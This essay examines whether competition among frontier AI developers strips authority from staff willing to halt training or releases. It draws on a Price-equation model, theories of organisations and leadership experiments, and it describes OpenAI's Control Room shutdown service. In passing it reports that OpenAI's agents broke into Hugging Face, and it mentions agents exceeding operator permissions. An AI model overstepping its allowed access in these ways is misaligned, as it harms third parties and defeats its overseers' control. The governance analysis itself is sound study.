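# Selection against people willing to halt AI systems inside AI companies

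## What the claim says and which decisions it is about

Frontier developers are the few companies that train the most capable AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Someone inside one of these companies sometimes has to decide whether to halt, meaning to stop a training run, withhold a finished model from release, or withdraw or switch off a system that people already use. A company that halts can lose its lead over rivals or the confidence of its investors. Some employees and directors, here termed halt-willing, would order or support a halt anyway.

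The claim is that competition among frontier developers strips halt-willing people of authority, and does so before the market punishes the companies they work for. It has three parts:

1. Some people with authority inside frontier developers are halt-willing.
2. Competition costs them that authority.
3. They lose it before their companies lose ground in the market.

Each part of the claim could be false on its own. Perhaps nobody senior was ever willing to accept the losses from a halt, so there was nobody for competition to select against. Perhaps such people do lose their posts, but for reasons that would apply equally in a company without rivals. Or the order could be reversed, with a cautious company losing customers first and its owners then replacing the management. This would be ordinary market discipline and would need no special theory.

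Writers on AI risk have mostly applied the selection argument to companies and countries. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that developers who invest less in keeping their systems under control can scale up faster, so the most powerful systems may end up with the least cautious developers. It adds that responsible developers may also have more money and talent, which would work against this effect. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the same concern about states. Both works describe between-firm selection, a change in the relative size or survival of companies (or countries). Within-firm selection is a change in who holds authority inside one company, through hiring, promotion, dismissal, resignation and reorganisation.

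*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) comes closer to describing what happens inside a company. It argues that many employees sincerely care about safety, but that their values "do not stand a chance against evolutionary pressures", because a company that slows down may perish. Its example is Anthropic, founded by safety-minded staff who left OpenAI. According to the paper, they later accepted the need to commercialise and now add to the pressure themselves. The paper asserts this with only one example and doesn't say who loses which post, or when. Its premise is also open to dispute. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), competition can weaken the willingness to intervene, but liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can push the other way.

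Selection between firms should make cautious companies shrink, whereas under selection within firms they may keep growing but stop being cautious. Common rules for all companies address the first by removing the market penalty for caution, while job protection and independent boards address the second by shielding the people who would order a halt.

### Three kinds of halt, and who decides

Stopping a training run is the least visible kind of halt, because outsiders seldom know that a run is under way. In August 2026 OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. Large runs use much of a company's computing capacity, so the head of research or the chief executive normally decides whether to stop one. A company's safety framework,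 its published policy on what it will do when a model reaches set levels of danger, can also require a halt. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to halt further development if a model reaches the top level, "Critical", before OpenAI has specified safeguards to match.

More people take part in decisions to withhold a release. Typically, a safety committee reviews the test results and makes a recommendation, the chief executive decides, and the board can overrule the decision, as in OpenAI's 2025 framework. That arrangement may change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a rewrite was under way, a month after OpenAI's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A company can also withhold a model from its customers while its own engineers use it every day. *Managing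 frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026), which confirms that the company held back a model named GPT-6.1 Astra, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, where employees use it for practical work, and another before external deployment.

Switching off a system in use is technically the easiest halt. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) described OpenAI's Control Room, a central service that can cut off any research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. If Control Room fails, every request for model output also fails. OpenAI already had separate means to take down the models that serve customers. A monitoring program can trigger a halt at this level, or the engineer on duty can order one, but the chief executive decides whether to withdraw a popular product permanently.

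The claim concerns halts that set a company back. Stopping one research job has almost no effect on the company and is unlikely to affect anyone's career. OpenAI says that its 2026 suspension of training and evaluation for its most capable models hurt its competitive position, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report that draws partly on the news site TechCrunch. The same report describes a borderline case, in which Anthropic delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks and said the decision was independent of any safety incident. The delay could still have been either a precaution or a matter of scheduling, and only a precaution would be evidence about who at Anthropic is willing to halt AI systems.

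The relevant kinds of authority are formal authority, which is the legal or written right to make a decision, and real authority, which is the ability to make the decision take effect and last. OpenAI's board had the formal authority to remove its chief executive in November 2023, but he was back five days later. Conversely, a safety adviser with no vote has real authority if the chief executive always follows their advice.

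Rules can also shift authority without any change of staff. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Under such a rule, a run stops unless somebody approves the documentation. A halt then doesn't depend on someone being brave enough to order it, and selection matters mainly among the people who give approval.

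### Investors, boards and employee shares

Training frontier models costs more than some developers earn. OpenAI lost an estimated $9 billion in 2025 on revenue of $13.1 billion, and investors covered the gap. OpenAI raised $40 billion in April 2025 at a valuation of $300 billion, and its valuation reached $852 billion in a round that closed in March 2026. Google and Meta can pay for their models from advertising profits, so the pressure of the next funding round falls mainly on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

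Investors who pay such prices expect growth, and they can react to a long halt well before customers do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) predicts that a developer that stalls will eventually shut down or be forced into a sale to owners who want to grow more aggressively. A forced sale falls between the two kinds of selection because the company survives but different people run it.

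The board of directors appoints and removes the chief executive, and in most companies the shareholders elect the board. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation has instead appointed the directors of the business since the restructuring in October 2025. It can remove them at any time, although it held only 26% of the shares immediately after the restructuring. Microsoft held 27%, and employees and other investors held the remaining 47%.

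Employees own shares because young companies cannot match the cash salaries of the largest technology firms. OpenAI set up its for-profit arm in 2019 partly so that it could offer equity, as its competitors did. Shares in a private company have no public market, so employees usually sell them through a tender offer, an arranged sale to investors at a price based on the company's valuation at the time. If a halt lowers the valuation just before a tender offer, the employees who would have to carry it out get less for their shares.

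The essay *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* argues that a company that pauses would keep losing the researchers who make models more capable to companies that don't. These researchers tend to have the highest status and the longest records in the company, and they can rally colleagues and threaten to leave for a rival that has not paused. One reader commented that shares in future profits would lose most of their value if capabilities work stopped, and recommended paying staff mainly in money. The essay's author admits to knowing almost nothing about how these companies run themselves, so the argument rests on incentives, not observed behaviour. A commentary from Brookings, the Washington research institute, disagrees, saying that researchers hear more criticism than chief executives do, have less reason to maximise the share price, and may sacrifice more for their values.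 It concedes that the line between worker and owner is blurred in AI companies. Both could be right about different employees, and neither offers data.

### How people lose authority, and what outsiders can see

| How authority goes | Usual public trace | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissal | Press reports, often with statements from both sides | The internal file |
| Resignation | A farewell post, or news from the next employer | Reasons the person has agreed not to discuss |
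| Reassignment | A new job title on LinkedIn, sometimes a leak | Who wanted the move |
| Dissolved team | A press report on where the work went | Whether the new teams can still object |
| Lost vote | Seldom any, since board minutes are private | The vote itself |
| No job offer in the first place | None for the individual | Nearly everything |
| Change of mind | Earlier and later statements by the same person | What changed it |

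Reassignments can leave little public evidence of selection. In July 2024 OpenAI moved Aleksander Mądry out of his post as head of Preparedness, the team that tracked catastrophic risks, without announcing it publicly. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the role in spring 2025, and outsiders learned of it weeks later when he wrote on LinkedIn that he had become an intern on a healthcare project. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* treats the two moves as a pattern. Candela said he left the role because he had been away from hands-on work for too long, and a company spokesperson said that a safety committee had taken over the governance work. These accounts don't show whether either man had ever tried to stop a model.

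Dismissals attract far more attention, and they can be just as hard to interpret. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, two of whom had helped to investigate the Hugging Face break-in (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him orally, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR, an outside evaluator he was supposed to talk to (The Indian Express, *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers*, 2026). Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI cited breaches of its policies on sensitive information and denied any link to safety concerns (Financial Express, *OpenAI defends firing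 three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*). The dispute is about contact with outsiders and the monitoring of models, and neither side has presented it as mainly about halting a system. Even on the researchers' account, the episode alone is weak evidence for the claim.

A list of known cases will therefore overrepresent dismissals and angry resignations. If selection within firms works mainly through hiring and quiet reassignment, the list will miss most of it. A resignation can also move authority to another company, as when OpenAI staff left to found Anthropic.

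### Three rival explanations

From outside, three other stories can look just like the claim.

A safety employee who leaves may never have had decision-making authority. Safety staff are employees whose job is to find, measure or reduce the risks of the company's AI systems, and most of them advise rather than decide. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, even the safety committee only makes recommendations. The chief executive or a delegate appoints its members and may decide without them. A departure counts as a loss of authority only if there is earlier evidence that the person had it, such as a launch that was delayed because they objected.

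People also leave for reasons unrelated to halts. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in 2026, and in any month some will leave for money, family, boredom or a start-up. Testing for selection requires comparing departures from the safety teams with those of colleagues of similar rank and length of service on other teams, which few published accounts of departures attempt.

The last rival explanation, that people changed their minds, is the hardest to separate from selection, because competition could also remove halt-willing people by leading them to change their views. Someone who favoured a halt in 2023 may have learned from events, revising their estimate of the risk when the feared harm did not arrive. Someone else may have dropped the same view under selection pressure, because holding it had become a disadvantage, and may describe the change in identical words. It helps to know whether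 the person can name the evidence that changed their mind, and whether people with no shares or job at stake moved in the same direction at about the same time.

### What would count for and against

The claim gains support if people willing to halt AI systems lose their posts more often than comparable colleagues, and if those losses cluster after a costly halt or an attempt at one. It gains more if outsiders can trace the pressure to a competitive source, such as investors or staff with offers from rivals, and if the successors are less willing to halt systems. The third part of the claim requires all this to happen while the company's revenue and valuation are still rising.

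If someone orders a costly halt and still has the same authority a year later, that is evidence against the claim, and several such cases would be strong evidence. A company that lost market share before it changed its leadership would also be strong evidence against it. If laboratories with no commercial rivals lost safety staff at the same rate as those with rivals, that would suggest that competition is not the cause.

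Public support for slowing down is harder to count as evidence for or against the claim. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Fortune, 2026). Signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor their models better, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. This appears to count against the claim, since these leaders have a lot of authority and have kept it.

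Being halt-willing means being ready to halt even at real harm to one's own company. A limit that binds every developer removes most of the competitive disadvantage of stopping, so a chief executive can sincerely want such a limit and still refuse to stop alone. The 2026 pause is better evidence of halt-willingness than support for a common limit, because OpenAI says it chose to pause without knowing whether other laboratories applied comparable standards.

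## Theory: how halt-willing people could lose authority faster than cautious companies lose markets

The third part of the claim comes down to speed. It holds only if halt-willing people lose authority faster than cautious companies lose their markets. Evolutionary biologists have an equation for comparing the two. George Price derived it in London around 1970, and in 1972 he extended it to populations that consist of groups. It splits the change in the average of any measurable trait into a part that comes from some groups growing faster than others and a part that comes from change inside the groups. Here the groups are frontier developers, and the trait is the share of authority that halt-willing people hold:

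Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄ + E(w Δz)/w̄

- z is the share of authority that halt-willing people hold in one company at the start of the year, between 0 and 1. Its average over all the companies is z̄, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over the year.
- w is the company's growth factor, its size at the end of the year divided by its size at the start. A company that grows by 2% has a w of 1.02. The average growth factor is w̄.
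- Δz is the change in z inside one company over the year.
- Cov(w, z) is the covariance of growth and halt-willing authority. To find it, take each company's growth factor minus the average, multiply that by the company's z minus the average, and average the products. The result is negative when companies with more halt-willing authority grow more slowly.
- E(w Δz) is the average of w times Δz, so a change inside a company counts for more if the company has grown.

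Cov(w, z)/w̄ is the between-firm term, and E(w Δz)/w̄ is the within-firm term. Authority here means real authority, which nobody can measure precisely, so the equation is useful mainly for showing which quantities matter and how they combine.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose four companies start at the same size. Halt-willing people hold 20% of the authority at companies A and B and 40% at companies C and D, so the average is 30%. Over a year, the more cautious C and D shrink by 2%, while A and B grow by 2%. Inside every company, halt-willing people keep 80% of their initial authority and everyone else keeps 90%. Those who remain take over the vacated authority in proportion to what they still hold. These numbers are invented.

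The average growth factor is exactly 1, so dividing by it changes nothing. At A and B, growth is 0.02 above average and z is 0.1 below average, so the product of the two deviations is −0.002. At C and D the signs swap, and the product is again −0.002. The between-firm term is therefore −0.002.

At A, halt-willing people keep 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 and the others keep 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The halt-willing share of what remains is 0.16/0.88, or 0.182, a fall of 0.018. At C, the same steps give 0.32/0.86, or 0.372, a fall of 0.028. The within-firm term is the average of these falls weighted by each company's growth, about −0.023.

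The industry average drops from 0.300 to 0.275, and 92% of the drop happens inside companies. If the same rates continue for five years, the average falls to 0.19. By then C and D still make up 45% of the industry, down from 50%, so someone watching only market shares would notice little. Without the difference in retention, five years of slower growth at C and D would have lowered the average only to 0.29.

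Other assumptions give quite different results:

| Change to the example | Between-firm term | Within-firm term | New average (from 0.300) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −0.002 | −0.023 | 0.275 |
| Halt-willing people keep 90%, like everyone else | −0.002 | 0 | 0.298 |
| After an accident customers prefer caution, so C and D grow by 2% and A and B shrink by 2% | +0.002 | −0.023 | 0.279 |
| The same accident also swaps the retention rates | +0.002 | +0.024 | 0.326 |
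| D gives 5% of its authority to halt-willing people who left its rivals | −0.002 | −0.015 | 0.283 |

If halt-willing people and their colleagues retain authority at the same rate, the within-firm term is zero, however high the turnover. If everybody lost half their authority in a year, for example, halt-willing people's share of authority inside each company would not change. Departures from safety teams are therefore evidence of selection only when compared with departures among other staff.

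An accident that sends customers to the cautious companies helps very little if halt-willing people keep losing authority inside them. Market shifts would offset that loss only if C and D grew by about 24% in the year while A and B shrank by the same percentage. An accident has a much larger effect if it also changes whom companies promote and keep.

When people move between companies, the within-firm term combines D's gain from recruits with everyone's losses, and separating the two requires a migration term. D's recruits raise its halt-willing share by about 0.031, or +0.008 averaged over the industry. The remaining −0.023 is the original loss. D finishes the year at 0.403, slightly above where it started, so it would look as if nothing had happened there. If the leavers start a new company instead, as Anthropic's founders did, the four-company calculation leaves them out.

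### Why change inside companies can be faster

The market penalty in the example is steeper than the personal one. Halt-willing people hold a 0.2 greater share of authority in C and D than in A and B, and C and D grow 4 percentage points more slowly. At that rate, a company run entirely by halt-willing people would grow 20 points more slowly than a company with none. The personal penalty is a 10-point difference in how much authority people keep.

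The within-firm term is still eleven times as large because selection acts on differences, and there are far more of them inside companies than between them. The variance of z (the average squared distance from its mean) between the four companies is 0.01. Inside a company, each unit of authority either belongs to a halt-willing person or doesn't, so the variance is z(1 − z), which is 0.16 at A and 0.24 at C. The average inside companies is 0.20, twenty times the variance between them.

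Price's extension makes this explicit by applying the equation a second time, to the people inside each company. For A, multiplying the variance of 0.16 by the difference in retention, −0.1, and dividing by the average retention of 0.88 gives −0.018, the same fall as before. Since the variance is largest when opinion splits evenly, halt-willing people lose authority fastest, other things equal, in an evenly divided company, and lose little where almost nobody would support a halt.

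The second application also produces a term for people who keep their authority but change their minds, which the example sets to zero. Suppose instead that nobody at C loses authority, but people with 7% of the halt-willing authority start opposing halts. C's halt-willing share then falls by 0.028, the same amount as when people lost their posts.

The equation is an identity, so it holds for any numbers. It can show that halt-willing people would lose authority faster than cautious companies lose markets at plausible-looking rates, but it cannot show that halt-willing people really keep 80% of their authority while others keep 90%, or that competition causes the difference. Those claims need a mechanism that treats the two groups differently and gets stronger as rivals press harder. Several theories of organisations offer a mechanism, but most were written about companies in general, and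 some apply equally well to a company with no rivals.

### Promotion contests

*Overconfidence, CEO Selection, and Corporate Governance* (Goel and Thakor, 2008) models a contest among managers to succeed a retiring chief executive. Rational managers judge risk correctly, overconfident managers underestimate it and diffident managers overestimate it. Overconfident managers therefore take on riskier projects than they realise. Because the results of risky projects vary more, the best result in the group often belongs to an overconfident manager. A board that wants to maximise the company's value is then more likely to promote an overconfident manager than a rational one, even though the overconfident manager sometimes makes investments that destroy value.

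A wider spread of possible earnings can raise a manager's chance of coming top, even if it lowers average earnings. Suppose nine managers run safe projects that each earn 5, and a tenth runs a project that earns either 10 or nothing, with equal odds. Both kinds of project earn 5 on average, but the tenth manager comes top half the time, compared with one time in ten in an even contest. If the chance of earning 10 falls to one in three, the project earns only 3.3 on average, but the manager still comes top a third of the time. If three of the ten managers take the gamble with equal odds, one of them comes top seven times out of eight.

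The result depends on the board rewarding the best outcome without fully discounting the risk behind it. A board that could see each project's odds would not need to rely on the score. The result reverses if the company instead dismisses whoever ranks last. The tenth manager in the example would then lose the job half the time, and the nine cautious ones would be much safer.

The board in the model has another reason for its choice, because a chief executive who dislikes risk tends to invest too timidly for the shareholders, and some overconfidence corrects this. Goel and Thakor find that overconfidence raises the company's value up to a point and lowers it beyond that. The board fires both excessively diffident and excessively overconfident chief executives. So the model predicts leaders who are somewhat overconfident, but it does not support the idea that recklessness always wins.

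Halt-willing people don't fit neatly into any of the three types. Someone may support a halt because they overestimate the danger or because they have judged it correctly. If a halt protects the company's own value, say by avoiding a ruinous lawsuit, a board in this model has no reason to punish the person who ordered it. Halts that mainly protect outsiders are riskier for whoever orders them. A board that maximises the company's value counts harm to the public only if it hurts the company through courts, regulators or lost customers, and it would see a chief executive who gives that harm more weight as a poor investor. The model's prediction for AI companies therefore depends largely on how much of the damage they would have to pay for.

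Goel and Thakor also find that overconfident chief executives spend too little on producing information. Safety testing before a launch produces information, so a company with such a leader might lack the evidence that would justify a halt, even if everyone willing to order one had stayed.

The managers in this contest compete with each other for a post, so the contest would be the same in a monopoly. Competition between companies would strengthen the effect if it raised the prize for a successful gamble, as it does in a market where the first company to release a product takes most of the profit. *Manager Attribute and CEO Selection*, an empirical study that builds on the model, finds disproportionately many overconfident chief executives working and retiring in innovative industries. AI is an innovative industry, so this is consistent with the theory, but the pattern could also arise without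 a promotion contest, because boards in such industries may look for confident people on purpose and confident people may prefer to work there. The study is also about confidence, and a confident person can still be willing to halt an AI system.

### Credit for harm that never happened

Promotion can also go wrong when the good results of caution are invisible. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) is about this problem and draws on more than a dozen case studies of American companies that tried to improve how they worked, in industries including semiconductors, cars, chemicals and oil.

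In Repenning and Sterman's model, a factory's output depends on the hours people work and on the capability of the process, for example how many usable units an hour of labour yields. A manager who needs more output can push people to work harder, which helps immediately. Or the manager can have them spend time on maintenance, training and finding the causes of defects, which raises capability but may take months or years. Hours are limited, so people under pressure take time from maintenance. Capability doesn't fall straight away, and for a while the factory produces more. Later the machines break down more often, output falls below where it began, and managers respond with more pressure. Repenning and Sterman call this the capability trap.

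Managers in the trap tend to overestimate how much pressure raises output. Suppose a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each person. The staff find two by cutting breaks and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours, concludes that people had been slacking, and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. The damage from the lost training and improvement appears much later, when hardly anyone connects it with the decision that caused it.

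Companies that depend on last-minute rescues reward the people who perform them. Repenning and Sterman argue that, over time, these "war heroes" make up more and more of senior management and favour others like themselves. One project leader told them he had got where he was by delivering programmes under duress. The argument is persuasive, but their evidence for this step comes from interviews. They report no promotion rates, so their work doesn't show how large the rescuers' advantage was.

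Halting an AI system is an extreme case of prevention. Everyone can see the downsides from the first day, but if the halt prevents an accident, the result looks the same as if the system had been safe all along. Skipping a round of safety tests, by contrast, makes the launch come sooner while any harm comes later, so colleagues who asked for more time can look merely slow.

Information can be lost as well as credit. Engineers at one of the companies called their weekly progress review the "liars' club" because everyone hid known defects, hoping that someone else's would come to light first and give them time to catch up. At another, the motto was never to reveal a problem without also having the solution. In a company like that, a halt-willing chief executive might never order a halt because nobody reports the problems that would justify one.

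The pattern depends on a long delay between neglect and damage, and on managers who cannot see what prevention has achieved. Repenning and Sterman describe two companies that escaped it. One of them, the chemicals company Du Pont, found in 1991 that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance per dollar of plant value than the leaders of its industry, while its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. A team led by Winston Ledet, a manager, turned its analysis into a role-playing game. When players took equipment offline for maintenance, costs rose and output fell at first, then both recovered. About 1,200 people had taken part by the end of 1992. At the plants that had adopted the programme by the end of 1993, direct maintenance costs fell by 20% on average, while at 23 comparable plants that hadn't, they rose by 7%. The account mentions no random assignment, so the plants may have differed in other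 ways too.

The other company was BP, at its oil refinery in Lima, Ohio. Maintenance costs there rose by 30% in the first six months, but the managers had seen the same early setback in the game and carried on. Pump failures fell from more than 640 in 1991 to 131 in 1998. The programme began below senior management, and its original champions were an equipment specialist, a maintenance training supervisor and an engineer.

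Despite these successes, company-wide cuts at Du Pont later took staff away from the programme and limited how far it could spread. Ledet took early retirement and sold the same approach to other firms, including BP. The account gives no sign that Du Pont pushed him out, but the company lost the person who had led the work.

Prevention could earn credit in Ohio because pumps fail often, so a drop from 640 failures to 131 is easy to see and price. AI companies could similarly credit people for preventing frequent small failures, such as agents exceeding the permissions their operators gave them, and anyone who reduced these failures could show the number at their next review. Nobody can show a similar reduction for a catastrophe that has never happened, because careful and lucky managers both have a record of zero.

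Competition between companies is one source of the pressure that starts the trap, but at Du Pont's plants it usually began with cost cuts after the oil crisis of 1973. Competition makes the trap more likely when it raises targets or shortens deadlines, and frontier developers that release new models every few months are probably under more of this pressure than refineries are.

### Attraction, selection and attrition

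Who holds authority in a company depends not only on who is promoted but also on who joins and who leaves early. *The People Make the Place Complicated* (Jackson and Chung, 2008) summarises the best-known theory of this, which the psychologist Ben Schneider set out in 1987. Schneider argued that the attributes of an organisation's people fundamentally determine how it behaves. An organisation attracts people who resemble its members, selects applicants who are similar to them, and loses the misfits. As the cycle repeats, the members become more alike.

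At a frontier developer that cares mainly about speed, this cycle would reduce the number of halt-willing people even if no executive decided to get rid of anybody. Fewer of them would apply, because they would expect to be unhappy there. Interviewers would turn down some of the applicants as a poor fit. Some of those hired would find that they were always the one objecting, and would leave.

The same steps would also increase the share of halt-willing people in a company whose founders care mainly about safety. The result depends on the assumption that people choose employers, and employers choose people, according to their attitude to halting as well as pay, location and the quality of the computers. The cycle reverses when the company's starting point is different, or when its reputation changes enough to attract another kind of applicant.

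The evidence for the sorting itself is mixed. *Do People Make the Place?* tested the attraction stage by comparing people who had job offers from two organisations, grouped by which offer they accepted. If attraction works as Schneider proposed, the two groups should have had different psychological needs. Of the needs measured, they differed only in the need for achievement, and the study concluded that the groups were substantially similar. That is weak support for attraction. The study didn't test whether misfits leave, and it measured general psychological needs rather than opinions about stopping AI systems. Such opinions may sort people more strongly, because they bear directly on the work.

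Schneider's theory also leaves out competition between companies, which could matter by speeding up hiring. In an invented example, halt-willing people hold 40% of the authority in a company that doubles in size within a year to keep up with a rival. Newcomers end up with half of all authority, and only a tenth of their half belongs to halt-willing people. The company's halt-willing share falls to 25%, although nobody has left, changed their mind or lost an argument. Slower growth would have given the founders more time to choose people who shared their view.

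If sorting works well enough, it undermines the third part of the claim. The within-firm term was large in the earlier example because each company contained people of both kinds. Suppose instead that sorting is complete, and halt-willing people hold all the authority at one company and none at the other three. The industry average is 0.25, and the within-firm term is zero because no company has a mix of people to select among. If the market penalty is as steep as before, the average falls by 0.0375 in a year, entirely because the halt-willing company shrinks relative to the others. That is faster than the total loss in the earlier example. So the more completely people sort into like-minded companies, the more the outcome depends on which companies survive, and the less it depends on who wins promotion within them.

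BP's refinery in Lima is an odd example of attrition working the other way. In 1996 BP first tried to sell it, then announced that the refinery would close, and some employees transferred or left. According to Ledet, those who remained had all chosen to be there, which gave them a clearer focus on the improvement work. He was promoting the programme at the time, so he had a reason to tell the story this way. BP found a buyer in 1998.

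### Exit and voice

In Schneider's account, misfits leave. Albert Hirschman's 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* examines how such departures affect an organisation. The economist describes two ways in which managers of a declining organisation learn that something is wrong. Through exit, customers stop buying or members leave, so revenue or membership falls. Through voice, people complain to management, to a higher authority or to anyone who will listen. Either can lead management to find and correct the fault, but problems arise when the people who would complain most effectively are also the first to leave.

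Hirschman's original case was the Nigerian railways, which had performed badly while facing competition from trucks. The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts that the customers with the strongest grievances, businesses with cargo to ship, quickly moved to trucks. Because the government owned and subsidised the railways, their managers had little reason to worry about the lost revenue, and they now had fewer angry customers. Hirschman thought the same could happen to public schools if the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones. Hirschman (1994) describes voice as "fatally weakened" when the most quality-conscious customers, or the most valuable members, leave.

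In the railway case, this happened because the most concerned customers had an alternative and their leaving did not hurt the managers much. Both conditions may also hold for safety staff at a frontier developer. Those most worried about a system are likely to resign first, and each resignation leaves the remaining objectors with one fewer ally. If that makes them less effective, the retention rate for halt-willing people falls as their share falls, and the decline speeds up. The worked example omits this effect because it holds retention fixed at 80%.

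Competition plays a clearer part here than in the other theories. A safety researcher with offers from three rival companies can leave more easily than one whose employer is the only company in the field. Rivals' vacancies therefore weaken voice inside a company even when the company is well ahead and under no pressure from them.

The mechanism reverses if departures are expensive for those in charge. Gehlbach's *A Formal Model of Exit and Voice* treats exit as a costly decision that an organisation's leaders can prevent by changing policy. Voice, meaning members' ability to take part in setting policy, is also costly, but it gives them a share of the surplus from avoiding exit. Suppose, with invented figures, that delaying a product would cost a company $10 million and that a group of staff will leave unless it is delayed. If replacing them would cost $30 million, the company saves $20 million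 by agreeing to the delay, and staff with a voice in the decision can bargain over part of that saving. If replacing them would cost $3 million, the company lets them leave.

On this account, employees' influence depends on how much their departure would hurt the company. Researchers who make models more capable are probably harder to replace than safety staff in most companies, so their threats to leave, which the essay on employee incentives described, would work against halts. Safety staff would have bargaining power if they were scarce, if regulators or customers required their approval, or if many colleagues were ready to leave with them. Loyalty can also preserve voice for a while, because someone attached to the company may stay and argue for longer than their prospects justify.

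Some people use exit and voice at once. Hirschman wrote that the hippies left ordinary society so spectacularly that their exit was closer to voice than that of earlier emigrants and pioneers. An employee who resigns with a public letter about a dangerous system does much the same. The letter may persuade a regulator or a journalist, and occasionally the former employer, but it doesn't give its writer a say in the next release.

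People who leave for a rival belong in the migration term, and the industry's loss depends on the post they get. If a head of safety who can delay launches moves to an equivalent post at another developer, the industry loses very little. If they become an ordinary researcher there or go to a university, the industry loses nearly all of that authority.

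## Experiments on whom groups choose to lead and how they treat people who say stop

A theory about who rises in a company depends on how people judge their colleagues, and researchers can test some of those judgements in experiments. They have let groups choose a leader, asked people to rate leaders who persisted or changed course, and had executives decide whether to withdraw a failing product. None of the experiments described here involved halting an AI system, and each isolates at best one step by which people willing to halt one could lose authority.

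### Groups that choose the most confident claim

Reuben, Rey-Biel and colleagues (2011), in *The Emergence of Male Leadership in Competitive Environments*, had groups of MBA students at the University of Chicago choose someone to compete for them. Fifteen months earlier, all 134 students had done the same arithmetic task, adding sets of four two-digit numbers for 150 seconds without a calculator, and had learned their scores.

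In the first part of the experiment, each student privately recalled that score and earned $50 if the answer was within one of the actual score. The students then formed groups of two to four and had five minutes to agree on a representative, who would repeat the task against the representatives of four other groups. If the representative won, every member of the group received $4 per correct answer, and the losing groups got nothing. Before the discussion, each student had to write down and announce the score they expected to get, and they could name any number.

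Even with $50 at stake, the students remembered their scores as higher than they were, men by 30.5% on average and women by 14.4%. The groups then chose representatives mostly by the scores members claimed, and the member with the highest claim was about 74 percentage points more likely to be chosen than the others.

The study is mainly about the effect on women, who made up 24% of the students but represented only 4 of the 33 groups. Excluding four groups that skipped the written claims, all of which chose men, 13.8% of groups had a female representative. That share would have been 20.7% if the groups had known the real scores and picked the best, and 15.5% if they had picked by remembered scores. Faulty memory alone therefore accounts for about three quarters of the gap between 20.7% and 13.8%. Students earned the most by recalling their scores accurately, so those who exaggerated believed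 what they reported.

The groups lost little by choosing this way. Their representatives remembered giving an average of 14.4 correct answers on an earlier task, when they had given 10.7, and they gave 10.9 when representing the group. Reuben and colleagues estimate that a group free of these biases would have gained about half a correct answer, less than 5% of the average score. This bears on the third part of the claim, about the order of events. If a group loses so little by choosing the wrong leader, its rivals will gain little advantage over it, and it can keep choosing overconfident leaders for a long time. A poor choice might harm an AI company more, because its chief executive does far more than add numbers.

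The experiment also varied the representative's personal prize between groups. It was a flat fee of $0, $20 or $75, paid whether or not the group won. On average, students claimed 0.08 more correct answers than they remembered when the fee was $0, 0.36 more when it was $20, and 0.93 more when it was $75. The difference between the highest fee and none was only weakly significant (p = 0.061), although $75 was a large incentive to exaggerate. A win with 11 correct answers paid each member $44, and an average group had a one in five chance of winning, so the group prize was worth about $9 to each member beforehand. The guaranteed $75 was worth about eight times as much. Yet across all the groups, half the students claimed exactly the score they remembered.

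In Goel and Thakor's promotion contest, overconfident managers win because their gambles sometimes succeed. In the Chicago experiment, overconfident students won before anyone had taken a risk, because the other students had only their claims to judge by. Past scores would have been a better guide, since their correlation with the new scores was 0.86, against 0.41 for the claims. Nobody at a frontier developer has a track record on catastrophic risk, so colleagues there have to judge one another's claims much as the Chicago students did.

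The experiment is evidence that groups reward confident claims they cannot check, but not that they reject people who urge caution. It didn't measure attitudes to risk, and caution would not have helped a representative. Someone who is too sure of their own ability may also be too sure of the safeguards they built, but overrating one's arithmetic is different from underrating the danger of an AI model.

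Cameron Anderson, Sebastien Brion, Don Moore and Jessica Kennedy (2012) studied social status, a wider outcome than a single vote. Status is the respect and influence a person has in a group, which is close to what real authority means here. Their paper, *A Status-Enhancement Account of Overconfidence*, reports six studies. In the first three, overconfident people gained higher status, both in groups that met briefly and in groups that lasted longer. In the fourth, overconfident people behaved in ways that made them look competent to others. In the last two, wanting status made people more overconfident. If the last result carries over to companies, a more powerful post may make its holder surer of themselves, and some people could become less willing to halt AI systems as they rise, without anyone selecting against them.

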